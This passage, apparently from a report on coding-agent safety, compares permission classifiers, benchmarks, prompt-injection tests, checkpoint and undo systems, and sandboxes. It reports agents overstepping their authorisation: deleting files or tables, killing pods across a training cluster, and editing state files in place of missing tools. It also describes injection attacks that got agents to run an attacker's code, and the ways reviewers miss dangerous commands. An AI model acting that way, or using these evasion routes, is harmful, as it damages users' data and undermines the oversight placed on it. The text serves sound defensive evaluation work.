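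The number of blocked actions is weak evidence of how much harm was prevented. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a refusal, as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a refusal even if each session had only 26 reviewed calls, all of them harmless.

### Ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 ambiguous prompts covering four kinds of operations work. In each prompt the user's goal is clear, but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk may not be. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with a reference answer.

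Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, with a 95% confidence interval from 73.8% to 87.4%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed by the classifier** | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| **File edits inside the project, not reviewed** | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| **All actions** | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

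Part of the gap between 81.0% and Anthropic's 17% exists because auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project without review, and 36.8% of the actions were such edits. When the command-line tool for a job was missing, agents often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect as using the tool. This happened most in tasks about clearing out old build files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. Agents might make fewer such edits on a machine with the usual tools installed.

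Coverage accounts for only about 11 percentage points of the gap, though. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 it reviewed. Most of the gap therefore comes from the workload. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that someone had recognised as wrong, while AmPermBench concentrates on requests that authorise only part of what the agent does, where the classifier's tendency to read consent too broadly causes the most errors. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to the workload and don't claim to contradict Anthropic.

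Each figure is a miss rate for the conditions of its own test. Anthropic's conditions are closer to a case where a developer names the branches to delete, while AmPermBench's are closer to one where a developer asks an agent with production access to "tidy things up".

The classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed and 29.7% of the dangerous ones, so on this workload a block did not indicate that an action was dangerous. A stricter classifier with the same weakness would block more dangerous actions, but it would also block about as large a share of the harmless ones.

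Ji and colleagues published their results in April 2026, before the changes that Anthropic described in August. Some of those changes, such as the git status check, could help with ambiguous requests, but ordinary edits inside the project still skip the classifier. If an agent repeated the same 253 actions today, even a perfect classifier would miss the 51 dangerous edits, which make up 36% of the dangerous actions.

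### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compares approval systems and includes a case in which a user asks an agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. The agent runs exactly that command, but the project's build file also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed the command.

One of their benchmarks, YoloFS-Ext, has 102 tasks like this, in which a harmless-looking command starts a tool that deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a safe version with the same request, files and command, but without the harmful code. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when nothing reviewed the commands. Auto mode also blocked the necessary command in 3.9% of the safe versions.

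The other benchmark, SABER, has 682 tasks, which are more varied and include planted instructions and plain mistakes by the agent. In SABER, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval.

These figures don't measure auto mode exactly as Anthropic ships it. Wu and colleagues kept its rules and two-stage design, but ran the classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the agent on another company's model. The runs without approval also used a different harness, which could explain part of the small differences. The figures also aren't miss rates, because they count harmful outcomes, and a task counts as safe if the agent never tries the harmful command.

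Wu and colleagues had one model judge each command in YoloFS-Ext from the full conversation. In another set of runs, the model also received a report of what the command had done in an isolated container.

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **The conversation** | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| **The conversation and predicted effects** | 3.9% | 61.8% |
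| **The conversation and observed effects** | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could prevent harm only by also blocking most of the safe twins. With predicted effects, it prevented more harm but still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, because the predictions did not establish what the command would actually do. Stricter instructions would not have supplied the information the reviewer lacked for this kind of harm.

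Wu and colleagues built both the approval system that reports effects and YoloFS-Ext, the benchmark on which it does best. The harm in YoloFS-Ext is hidden in exactly the place their system examines. When they replaced auto mode's classifier in Claude Code with their system, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext, but only from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER, which other researchers designed.

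### Do guardrails follow authorisation?

A reviewer can score well by learning that certain operations are usually bad. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by keeping the operation fixed and changing only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund may be allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it.

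The test has 50 scenarios, each with two contexts that permit the operation and two that forbid it. Three security experts independently labelled all 200 contexts and agreed on 186. A reviewer that always blocks or always approves gets exactly half of the 200 right.

The researchers tested eight guardrails, but not auto mode. Two made no mistakes on the 160 contexts held back for the final test. Another, Qwen3Guard, approved all 80 permitted requests but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It checks for harmful content, and a forbidden refund request contains none.

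Some apparent refusals were failed reviews. When Jing and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give its findings and evidence along with its decision, it often gave an answer the harness couldn't read, so the harness blocked the operation. In one run this set-up blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of the blocks came from unreadable answers and only 22 were real refusals. It also let through just ten of the 80 permitted requests. Forcing the model to answer in the right format raised that to 71 and still let no forbidden request through, so a team that counted only forbidden actions would have seen no difference between the two set-ups.

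Adding another reviewer can also do more harm than good. In a separate test, the researchers used 1,215 access requests from public examples of two permission systems and took the correct answers from those systems' own software.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 1 | 757 |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard** | 12 | 588 |
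| **Both have to approve** | 0 | 586 |

The additional reviewer prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 legitimate requests. That could be worthwhile if the wrong approval would have exposed a customer database, but users are likely to switch off a guardrail that keeps blocking legitimate work.

These tests give the reviewer the policy and the evidence for a single decision, whereas a coding agent's classifier has to find the user's consent in a long conversation, without most tool results. Two guardrails' perfect scores therefore suggest that a model can apply a clear permission correctly. AmPermBench shows how badly a classifier can do when the permission is vague.

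### The August 2026 evidence

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published several new tests but no updated false-positive rate. It also didn't report a new result for the 52 overeager actions, so the post doesn't show whether the classifier had become better at catching such actions, which is what Anthropic built it to do.

The evidence from ordinary use is the comparison of flagged sessions described earlier, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic says the rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity, so the difference doesn't depend on the cutoff.

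The figures also don't give a miss rate, because they count sessions that ended in harm. A session in which the classifier blocked several dangerous attempts is counted the same as one with no such attempts. The figures still show that some serious actions got past auto mode in real work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly in a two-week pilot. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the repository and clearer rules on handling data. Apollo tested it again, including with attacks Anthropic had never received.

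On those unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Over all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If its miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, it fell to about 8%, because the new misses offset some of the gain. The results on unseen attacks are good evidence that the improvement carries over to new attacks of the same kind.

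The 7% miss rate was measured on deliberately malicious attacks, so it can't replace the 17% from March. Anthropic warns that it isn't the miss rate for real traffic. A clearly malicious upload may be easier to recognise than an agent's overeager attempt to help. The pilot also has no published false-positive rate, so it's unclear whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless work.

### No success in 720 injection attempts

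Anthropic also commissioned an outside evaluator, Trajectory Labs, to test agents against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The ten runs of one scenario are likely to succeed or fail together, so the evidence is closer to 72 trials than to 720. Zero successes in 720 independent trials would rule out success rates above about 0.4%, while zero in 72 would rule out only rates above about 4%.

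The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it, leaving auto mode almost nothing to stop. In bypass mode, which has no classifier, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models. That is two successes in 2,160 if three models each faced all 720 attempts. The evaluators had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so an attacker who developed them against the current models might succeed more often.

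In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why this is a general problem with such tests. If the agent's model ignores a planted instruction, it never proposes the attacker's action, so the defence never has to judge it. Their tool instead presents a defence with actions that a task doesn't need, whether or not an agent would propose them. They tested five defences, including auto mode, and found that a defence's attack success rate didn't show how much unnecessary access it left open. The scores also changed when they repeated the same questions.

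A difference is easier to see in the Codex results. The same attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode and in 5.83% with Auto-review, a fall of about 70%. But Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the test doesn't show how much of the fall is due to the reviewer and how much to the sandbox.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of paid testers. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and wants independent confirmation of the 720 attempts. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch malicious code inside a package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to run.

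An outside result soon supported his caution. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried three versions of an attack five times each on Opus 5 in auto mode, and got it to run an attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts. Fifteen runs can't establish how common such attacks are. But Opus 5 had no failures in the 720 attempts, and that earlier result didn't carry over to an attack built for this target.

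In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and that its classifier is a best-effort convenience, "not a security guarantee". Willison (2026) notes that the classifier made both kinds of error in one incident. It allowed the malicious program to start, then blocked the agent's command to stop the program after the agent noticed the problem.

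## How far can undoing replace preventing?

Undoing can replace preventing for most damage to local files, if someone notices the damage and the agent can't reach the saved copy. It helps much less with actions whose effects leave the machine.

The idea is to let the agent act freely on a copy and decide afterwards which changes become real. In the formula for expected harm, this leaves the probability of a harmful action, p(a), unchanged and lowers its cost, c(a). If restoring the old state costs r, and the user notices the damage in time with probability d, the average cost falls from c to

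d · r + (1 − d) · c.

Suppose an agent overwrites a file that would take four hours to rewrite but two minutes to restore. If the user notices nine times in ten, being able to restore the file cuts the average time lost from 240 minutes to about 26. Making the restore instant would save less than two more minutes, while noticing every time would save almost 24. An undo system therefore has to show people what changed as well as keep the old version.

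### Git and separate working copies

Git can restore any version of a file that a developer has committed. But Zhong and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover files outside the repository or files that developers have set it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. They also note that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete.

Uncommitted work is easy to lose. In the forum thread *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user reported losing all uncommitted changes during an agent session. Someone replied that this was a bug in one of Cursor's own operations and that the changes should still be in git's stash, where git keeps work set aside for later.

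A git worktree is a second working folder that shares the repository's history. The agent edits and tests there, and the developer later merges the result or deletes it. This separates the agent's edits from the developer's, but the agent can still write to the original folder or damage the shared history. A new worktree also lacks ignored files, such as local settings. If both folders use the same local database, a migration the agent tests in one changes the data for both.

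In April 2026, Codex CLI users had to rely on git to undo the agent's changes. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (2026), version 0.125 had no undo function ready for general use, and OpenAI had removed an experimental one after it caused more problems than it solved.

### What product checkpoints restore

Many other products save checkpoints, which are automatic copies of files that the user can restore. The table shows what the vendors promise in their documentation.

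| Product | What a restore brings back | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** (September 2026) | Files the agent edited with its built-in file tools | Changes made through the shell, most subagents' edits, linked files |
| **Copilot CLI** (September 2026) | Files that Copilot changed | Files over 10 MB, and any turn that changed more than 500 files |
| **VS Code** | Affected files in the workspace | Effects of terminal commands, network requests, deployments and changes to outside services |
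| **Gemini CLI** (August 2026) | All files in the project | Files outside the project |
| **Cursor** (July 2025) | The agent's changes to the code | The user's own edits |
| **Kiro CLI** | Files changed during the session | Files outside the working folder |

The Cursor entry is old, but a reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3* confirms that checkpoints work the same way in the newer version. Checkpoints are off by default in Gemini CLI.

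The most serious gap in undoing is changes made by shell commands. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's rewind function can't reverse them, so a file the agent deletes with a shell command stays deleted. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* describes a similar gap in the editor's list of pending edits, which leaves out changes made through the terminal. A user could review every edit on the list without seeing that a script had removed a folder.

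Checkpoints also differ in how much work they undo at once. Claude Code saves one before each user prompt. If the agent then works alone for an hour and makes one bad edit near the end, restoring the checkpoint discards the good edits too. Gemini CLI saves the state just before a tool call. After a restore, it offers the same call again so the user can run, change or skip it.

Restoring can also destroy work. In *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*, a Cursor user reported in August 2025 that a restore couldn't be reversed, although the dialog text said it could. In an earlier version of Copilot CLI, a rewind reverted the whole workspace, including the user's own edits. According to a GitHub page, it now restores only files that Copilot changed and skips any that the user has edited since. The same page still has a warning, probably left over from the earlier design,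 that a rewind reverts everything, including manual edits and the results of shell commands. A user who believed it might rely on a rewind to undo changes that it no longer reverts.

Few of these checkpoints include a database. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* describes an exception, in which users can choose to restore the app's database during a rollback. But in a live app, this deletes the records customers have added since the checkpoint.

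### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built in response to their 290 reports, closes the shell gap by sitting between the agent's commands and the computer's real file system. It catches a change to any file, whichever program makes it.

When a command creates or edits a file, YoloFS writes the new contents to a separate store, and when a command deletes a file, it only marks the path as absent. The real files stay unchanged, but later commands see the changed version, so the agent can build and test as usual. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them to the real file system or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

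YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command created, modified or deleted. If the effects look wrong, the agent can return to the state before the command and try something else. Returning doesn't erase the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect them and the agent can go back to them.

These snapshots add little overhead because YoloFS keeps a log of changes and marks a point in the log for each snapshot, rather than copying all the files. It copies a changed file only when a later command writes to that file again.

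Restoring files can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS controls access to files in advance. The user can set a path to "allow", "read-only", "deny", "ask", or "ask before writing", and the rule for a folder covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. The user doesn't have to write all the rules at the start. When a command touches a path set to "ask", YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path, the operation and the program responsible. The user can decide for this one access or save the answer as a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

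Suppose the agent builds a project that includes a malicious package, and the package's build script tries to read the developer's login key and change the shell's startup files. An ordinary approval prompt would show only the build command. YoloFS lets the build start and asks for approval when the script tries to read the key, which is much easier to judge than the build command. It holds the change to the startup files along with all other file changes, and its report to the agent lists both that change and the attempt to read the key.

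### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would notice such damage and undo it. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a linter or a cleanup script, also deleted or overwrote files. The destructive code was in a readable script in some tasks, and behind a chain of files or inside a compiled program with no source code in others. The researchers didn't tell the agent to look for harm.

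| Set-up | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| **Claude Code with YoloFS** | The agent undid the damage in 8 and accepted it in 3, where the changes were still waiting for the user |
| **Claude Code** | Damage in 10, and a question to the user in 1 |
| **Codex** | A request to run the command outside the sandbox in all 11 |
| **Copilot CLI** | Damage in 10, and a question to the user in 1 |
| **Gemini CLI** | Damage in 9, and a failure to run the command in 2 |

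In one of the eight successes, a compiled linter deleted two source files. The agent saw the deletions in the report, reasoned that this was unusual for a linter and rolled back the change. It could not read the linter's source code, so reviewing the command beforehand would have revealed little.

The other three tasks were a deployment, an installation and a configuration repair. The deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deploying. The installation replaced two settings files with production defaults, and the agent called the change safe and expected. The repair tool reset two configuration files, and the agent read both and accepted the resets as fixes.

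In all three, the damage looked like something the task might require. The agent had information about what had changed, but not about what the user wanted. Action classifiers have the same problem determining consent, and seeing the effects doesn't solve it.

YoloFS kept the real files safe in all 11 tasks, but in those three, the outcome depends on the user reviewing and rejecting the changes. The researchers didn't test whether people would do this. Their projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted source folder would stand out in the review. After a long session on a large project, the same deletion might be one line among hundreds, and a tired user could commit all the changes. The final review still has an advantage over approval prompts because it comes once and shows effects instead of commands.

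Eight successes in 11 tasks also give only a rough estimate of the agent's success rate. Even if these tasks were typical of hidden damage, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 94%.

### What the review costs

The second test measured interruptions over 112 routine tasks. Each task was a single file operation, such as copying or deleting, on a path inside the project, outside it or reached through a link. A test program simulated the user, approving every request and choosing "don't ask again" where possible.

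| | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task | Interruptions per task inside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code with YoloFS** | 99% | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Claude Code** | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Codex** | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Copilot CLI** | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| **Gemini CLI** | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

YoloFS roughly halved how often Claude Code interrupted the user, without lowering its success rate. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS required no permission prompts. Codex did as well with a sandbox, but it lets commands change the project's real files, while YoloFS holds those changes back.

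The count covers only moments when the agent had to wait for the user, so it leaves out the review before the commit. If that review counts as one more interruption, a session with a single task would average 1.4 interruptions with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. The averages would be equal at two tasks per session, and YoloFS would have fewer interruptions at three or more. A careful review of many changes also takes longer than answering a prompt.

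YoloFS adds little computing time. In its designers' own tests, reading and writing a large file through YoloFS was within about 2% of normal speed, and committing more than 100,000 files in a realistic test on the Linux source code added 3.5 seconds. But YoloFS is a research system and runs only on Linux.

### Snapshots of a whole machine

Restoring files isn't always enough, because a running program keeps some of its state in memory. If an agent starts a database server and someone then restores only the files, the server may keep using data that no longer matches the disk. *Returning to Development States* (2026) concludes that simpler methods are often enough when a task mainly concerns files, and that full snapshots become more useful when progress includes changes to databases, services or installed packages.

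A full snapshot saves files and memory together. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes this much faster by saving only what changed since the last snapshot. In the paper's workload, a typical step changed about 0.005% of the files' contents and 12% of the program's memory. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty one on top. To save the program, it keeps a frozen duplicate that it can copy when the agent goes back to that snapshot.

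| | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| **DeltaBox** | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| **CubeSandbox** | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| **E2B** | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

DeltaBox's designers took these measurements themselves. They built it for training models and for searches in which an agent tries many paths and repeatedly backtracks. A developer who wants protection from accidents needs far fewer restores. Taking a snapshot before each of 300 tool calls would add about five minutes to a session with E2B and about three seconds with DeltaBox, so even E2B would be tolerable for a long unattended job.

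A less resource-intensive approach uses transactions, as databases do, so that a group of changes either takes effect completely or not at all. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that copies the workspace before any command that might change it. The sandbox restores the copy if the command fails and deletes it if the command succeeds.

In Yan's own test, this worked in all 20 attempts. But the sandbox undoes changes only when the exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure, indicates failure. It can clean up after an installation that breaks halfway, but it would keep the result of a script that deletes the wrong folder and finishes normally. Most overeager actions are like that script, because the agent's command does exactly what it was written to do.

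Yan puts the extra time at 14.5%, but the reported times rise from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of about 39%. The project was 250 MB, and copying a larger one would take longer. Nobody can yet say which of these designs works best, because researchers almost never compare isolation systems on a shared benchmark, as Rashidi found in a survey of 39 papers.

### What nobody can take back

All these systems restore only state that they control, so they can't undo an effect that has reached someone else's computer. If an agent uploads a login key to an attacker's machine, restoring the developer's files doesn't remove the key from that machine. The developer can cancel the key, but can't take back data the attacker has already copied with it. An email to customers or a published package is just as hard to recall once people have read or installed it.

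Yan notes that a snapshot can't "un-send" a request to a remote service, and proposes compensating transactions, which are actions that reverse earlier ones. If the agent rents a cloud server and a later step fails, the sandbox would tell the provider to shut the server down. This works when the original action created something, but a deletion can be reversed only if the service kept a copy, and a refund doesn't undo the trouble a wrong charge has caused.

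A saved copy helps only if the agent can't delete it. PocketOS's newest backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. Gemini CLI stores its checkpoints on the developer's machine, so an agent with unrestricted shell access could delete them along with the project. YoloFS avoids this by keeping its store where the agent's commands can't reach it.

The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for a person's approval for network access, credentials, deployments, publishing, destructive file operations and changes to git history, because the consequences can extend beyond the sandbox. That list is too broad for an agent whose file changes wait for review, since the user can still reject a deletion or a rewritten local history. The rest of the list should still require approval, as the table shows.

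| Action | What undoing can do | What still needs prevention |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing or deleting local files** | Restore them fully, if someone notices | Access to the saved copies |
| **Changing a local test database** | Restore it from a full snapshot | Access to the saved copies |
| **Reading a secret** | Nothing, though the owner can replace a key | The read itself, or every route by which the secret could leave |
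| **Sending a message, uploading data or publishing** | Little once others have received it | The sending |
| **Changing or deleting remote data** | Restore it if the service keeps an older version | The change, unless the agent's credentials can't touch that version |
| **Deleting backups** | Nothing, unless another copy exists | The deletion |

The owner of a service can sometimes make an action easier to undo, as Railway did by delaying deletions for 48 hours. The delay helps only if someone notices the request within that time.

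## How should guidance and hard limits be combined?

For most work, a developer should use hard limits to prevent harm that nobody can undo, and guidance and review for everything else. Some developers disagree and count only the hard limits as security, while Anthropic argues that an automatic reviewer already protects people better than the approval prompts they click through.

### Only limits outside the model count as security

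Zed turned its sandbox on by default for all users in version 1.14 because, it says, nobody can trust an agent to judge whether the user would want an action. It concedes that telling an agent to leave certain files alone is often enough, but its argument for a sandbox is mainly about attackers. Suppose an outside contributor's proposed change to a project includes an altered AGENTS.md that tells the agent to upload an API key. When the developer asks an agent to review the proposal, the agent reads the attacker's text as the project's own rules. Better written guidance wouldn't help much, because the attack arrives as guidance. A sandbox that blocks the upload works regardless of which instructions the agent follows.

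Rashidi's survey describes the same reasoning in security research that treats the model as an untrusted component. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing around it limits its actions, and an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the system blocks the action. In one study the survey covers, a fixed policy check before each tool call cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, assuming nobody had compromised the check.

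Willison concluded in August 2026 that he should look for a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This goes further than a sandbox because it also covers what a remote service would do at the agent's request.

Limits outside the model can fail too. Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, had a category for coding agents that excluded attacks that only work with permission checks turned off. According to Rashidi, contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Zed calls its sandbox one layer among several. The sandbox covers the agent's terminal and its tool for fetching web pages, but not its editing tool or outside agents connected to the editor.

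A sandbox also can't distinguish wanted edits from unwanted ones inside the project, where most of the publicly reported harm occurred. None of the access-control papers in Rashidi's survey deals with agents that go beyond a harmless request. There is therefore a very strong case for using hard limits against attackers, and a weaker one for using them against an agent that removes the wrong file while tidying up.

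### Reviewed autonomy is safer than prompts nobody reads

Anthropic compares auto mode with users' actual habit of approving nearly everything, and in its study of paid testers the classifier did much better. On 22 October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

A reviewer can also stop an action that the agent's permissions allow. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units that run programs in a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of GPUs in the middle of training jobs. The classifier reviewing the agent's commands flagged them before they ran. Engineers who run training jobs need to be able to stop some of them, so a fixed limit would have had to distinguish this engineer's jobs from everyone else's.

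Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its team and enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests, but busier developers may be more likely to choose auto mode.

Willison objects, though, that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. The study also had no group with a sandbox or a withheld credential, so it shows that a classifier does better than a distracted person, but not that it can replace a fixed limit.

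For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. This advice is in tension with the study, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands. Review probably works better when it is rare and the reviewer knows that the stakes are high, but a person's approval still shouldn't be the only safeguard on an agent's access to a production database.

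### Fixed limits around irreversible harm, guidance inside them

A UT Austin course teaches students to decide deliberately and separately what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Permission rules give finer control inside a sandbox, whose boundary holds regardless of those rules, but they are the only layer of protection if there is no sandbox. The course calls a prompt that the user clicks through without reading "configuration debt" and tells students to fix the rule instead of trying to pay more attention.

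OpenAI makes a similar distinction for GPT-6.2, the pair of models it released on 17 November 2026. Its suggested prompts, described in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, tell the model to keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions and to check in before doing anything irreversible or destructive. These prompts are soft guidance, so they depend on the model recognising which actions are irreversible, which the agent in the PocketOS case apparently failed to do.

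The main reason to combine guidance and hard limits is that hard limits interfere with some kinds of work more than others. A hard limit interferes little when the harmful action is easy to name and the task rarely needs it, as with deleting a production database. When harmless and harmful actions look alike, as with editing source files, a hard limit would also block useful work. Guidance interferes less in those cases, and git can repair most mistakes.

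The main objection is that whoever decides what belongs on each side will make mistakes. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals with errors in the policy itself. Crane didn't know that his token could delete volumes, so he would have put it on the harmless side. Anyone who relies on hard limits has this problem, with or without guidance. Testing what the agent can reach can reduce it, and a classifier may catch some of what the list leaves out.

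Of the three approaches, combining the controls has the most support, because sandboxes and reviewers mostly fail in different ways. The supporting evidence covers each control separately and doesn't include tests of combinations on ordinary coding work.

### A procedure for one task

1. **List what the agent can reach.** The list should name effects: which files the agent can change, which secrets it can read, which sites it can contact and what each credential allows. It should include credentials that lie on the machine for some other purpose. Trying a few of these actions with harmless files shows whether the list is right.
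2. **Mark what nobody can undo.** This includes sending private data to an outsider, and any deletion that might go unnoticed or that leaves no copy out of the agent's reach.
3. **Withhold or fence off whatever is marked.** If the task doesn't need a credential, the agent shouldn't have it. If one step needs it, the agent can get a narrower credential for that step. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a research system that issues a permission for one subtask and revokes it when the subtask ends, so that the agent doesn't carry it into the next one.
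4. **Choose guidance and review for the rest.** Automatic checks suit rules that a program can test, and written rules suit those that need interpretation. A classifier is useful for commands whose danger depends on what the user asked for. UT Austin recommends adding permission rules one at a time, when a prompt has become annoying and the user can say why skipping it is safe.

The third step may block work that the task requires. The developer then has to weigh the blocked work against the harm that the limit prevents.

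### Three tasks

| | Local refactor | Dependency upgrade | Production migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the task needs** | Project files and tests | Project files, tests and a site that hosts packages | Migration code, a test database and, at the end, the live one |
| **What nobody can undo** | Loss of files with no other copy, or a leaked secret | A secret leaked by a malicious package | Loss of live data that no backup holds |
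| **Hard limits** | Writes only in the project, no network, secrets unreadable | The same, but with access to the package site | No production credential for the agent, and backups out of its reach |
| **Guidance and review** | Stated scope, linters and tests | Rules on versions, tests and a review of what changed | Plan review, a rehearsal on a copy and a person who approves the release |

A refactor reorganises code without changing what it does. The hard limits barely interfere with this work, since most tests run without the network. The developer should first commit the current work and copy any files that git ignores, such as a local database. After that, the most likely harm is a bad edit, which git can reverse. Approval prompts would add little, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project. The developer's time is better spent on tests that would fail if the program's behaviour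 changed.

A dependency upgrade can look just as routine, but it runs new code from outside the team. In the March rules that Willison excerpted, auto mode's exception for packages already listed in the project's files applied only if the agent hadn't changed the list during the session. An upgrade often changes that list, so the classifier would have to judge the installation without knowing what the new version contains. Willison pointed to an attack that same morning involving the Python package LiteLLM, which put projects at risk if they hadn't fixed the exact versions of their packages.

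If a sandbox contains no secrets and can reach only the package site, a malicious package has little to steal and few places to send it. This protection ends once the developer runs the program from an ordinary terminal, so the first builds and test runs after an upgrade belong in the sandbox too.

An agent can do nearly all the work of a production migration without touching production. It writes the migration, runs it on a restored copy of the database, and reports which tables changed and how many rows. A person compares that report with the plan, and a deployment system then runs the approved version with a credential that the agent never holds. The test run helps because someone who reads only the command may miss a table deletion hidden in a build file. If the agent has to investigate live data first, a read-only credential keeps it from changing the data but not from leaking it, so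 the network limits should stay on.

### When does withholding a credential pay?

Setting up a separate deployment step takes time, and so does using it. The following example shows when that time is well spent. It uses the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions, and every other input is invented:

- 2% of runs attempt a dangerous action
- the action costs 200 hours if it succeeds
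- withholding the credential takes 4 hours to set up and 0.1 hours (six minutes) of extra work per run
- without the credential, the action always fails

With the classifier alone, the expected loss per run is 0.02 × 0.17 × 200 = 0.68 hours. Withholding the credential replaces that loss with 0.1 hours of work, saving 0.58 hours per run. Setup takes 4 hours, and 4 / 0.58 = 6.9, so the time saved exceeds the setup time after 7 runs.

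If the action's damage takes only half an hour to repair, the expected loss is about six seconds per run, far less than the six minutes of extra work. Withholding the credential would then never save time overall, even if every run attempted the action.

In general, the limit breaks even after F / (qmc − k) runs, where q is the share of runs that attempt the action, m the miss rate, c the time lost to the action, F the setup time and k the extra work per run. It never breaks even if qmc is at most k. With the 200-hour loss, the break-even point depends heavily on q.

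| Runs that attempt the action | Expected loss per run, classifier alone | Withholding pays after |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 3.4 hours | 2 runs |
| **2%** | 0.68 hours | 7 runs |
| **1%** | 0.34 hours | 17 runs |
| **0.5%** | 0.17 hours | 58 runs |
| **0.1%** | 0.034 hours | Never |

The dividing line is about 0.29%, or one run in 340. Few teams know their own rate well enough to say which side they are on. A team that saw no dangerous attempts in 300 runs could still have a true rate as high as 1%.

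The miss rate matters less within its plausible range. At a 9% miss rate, the hard limit becomes worthwhile after 16 runs, and at 30%, after 4. If the user's requests are as vague as those in AmPermBench, where auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions, the limit becomes worthwhile after 2 runs.

Experience is a poor guide to this decision. In the original example, a team that relies on the classifier alone has only a 2.4% chance of the loss in its first 7 runs. Nearly every such team would see nothing go wrong and conclude that it had saved 4.7 hours.

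An average also treats one loss of 200 hours the same as 200 losses of one hour, though a small company may be able to absorb only the one-hour losses. That is a reason to withhold the credential even somewhat below the dividing line. The rate from ordinary work no longer applies if an attacker can plant instructions where the agent will read them.

### Do better models make guidance sufficient?

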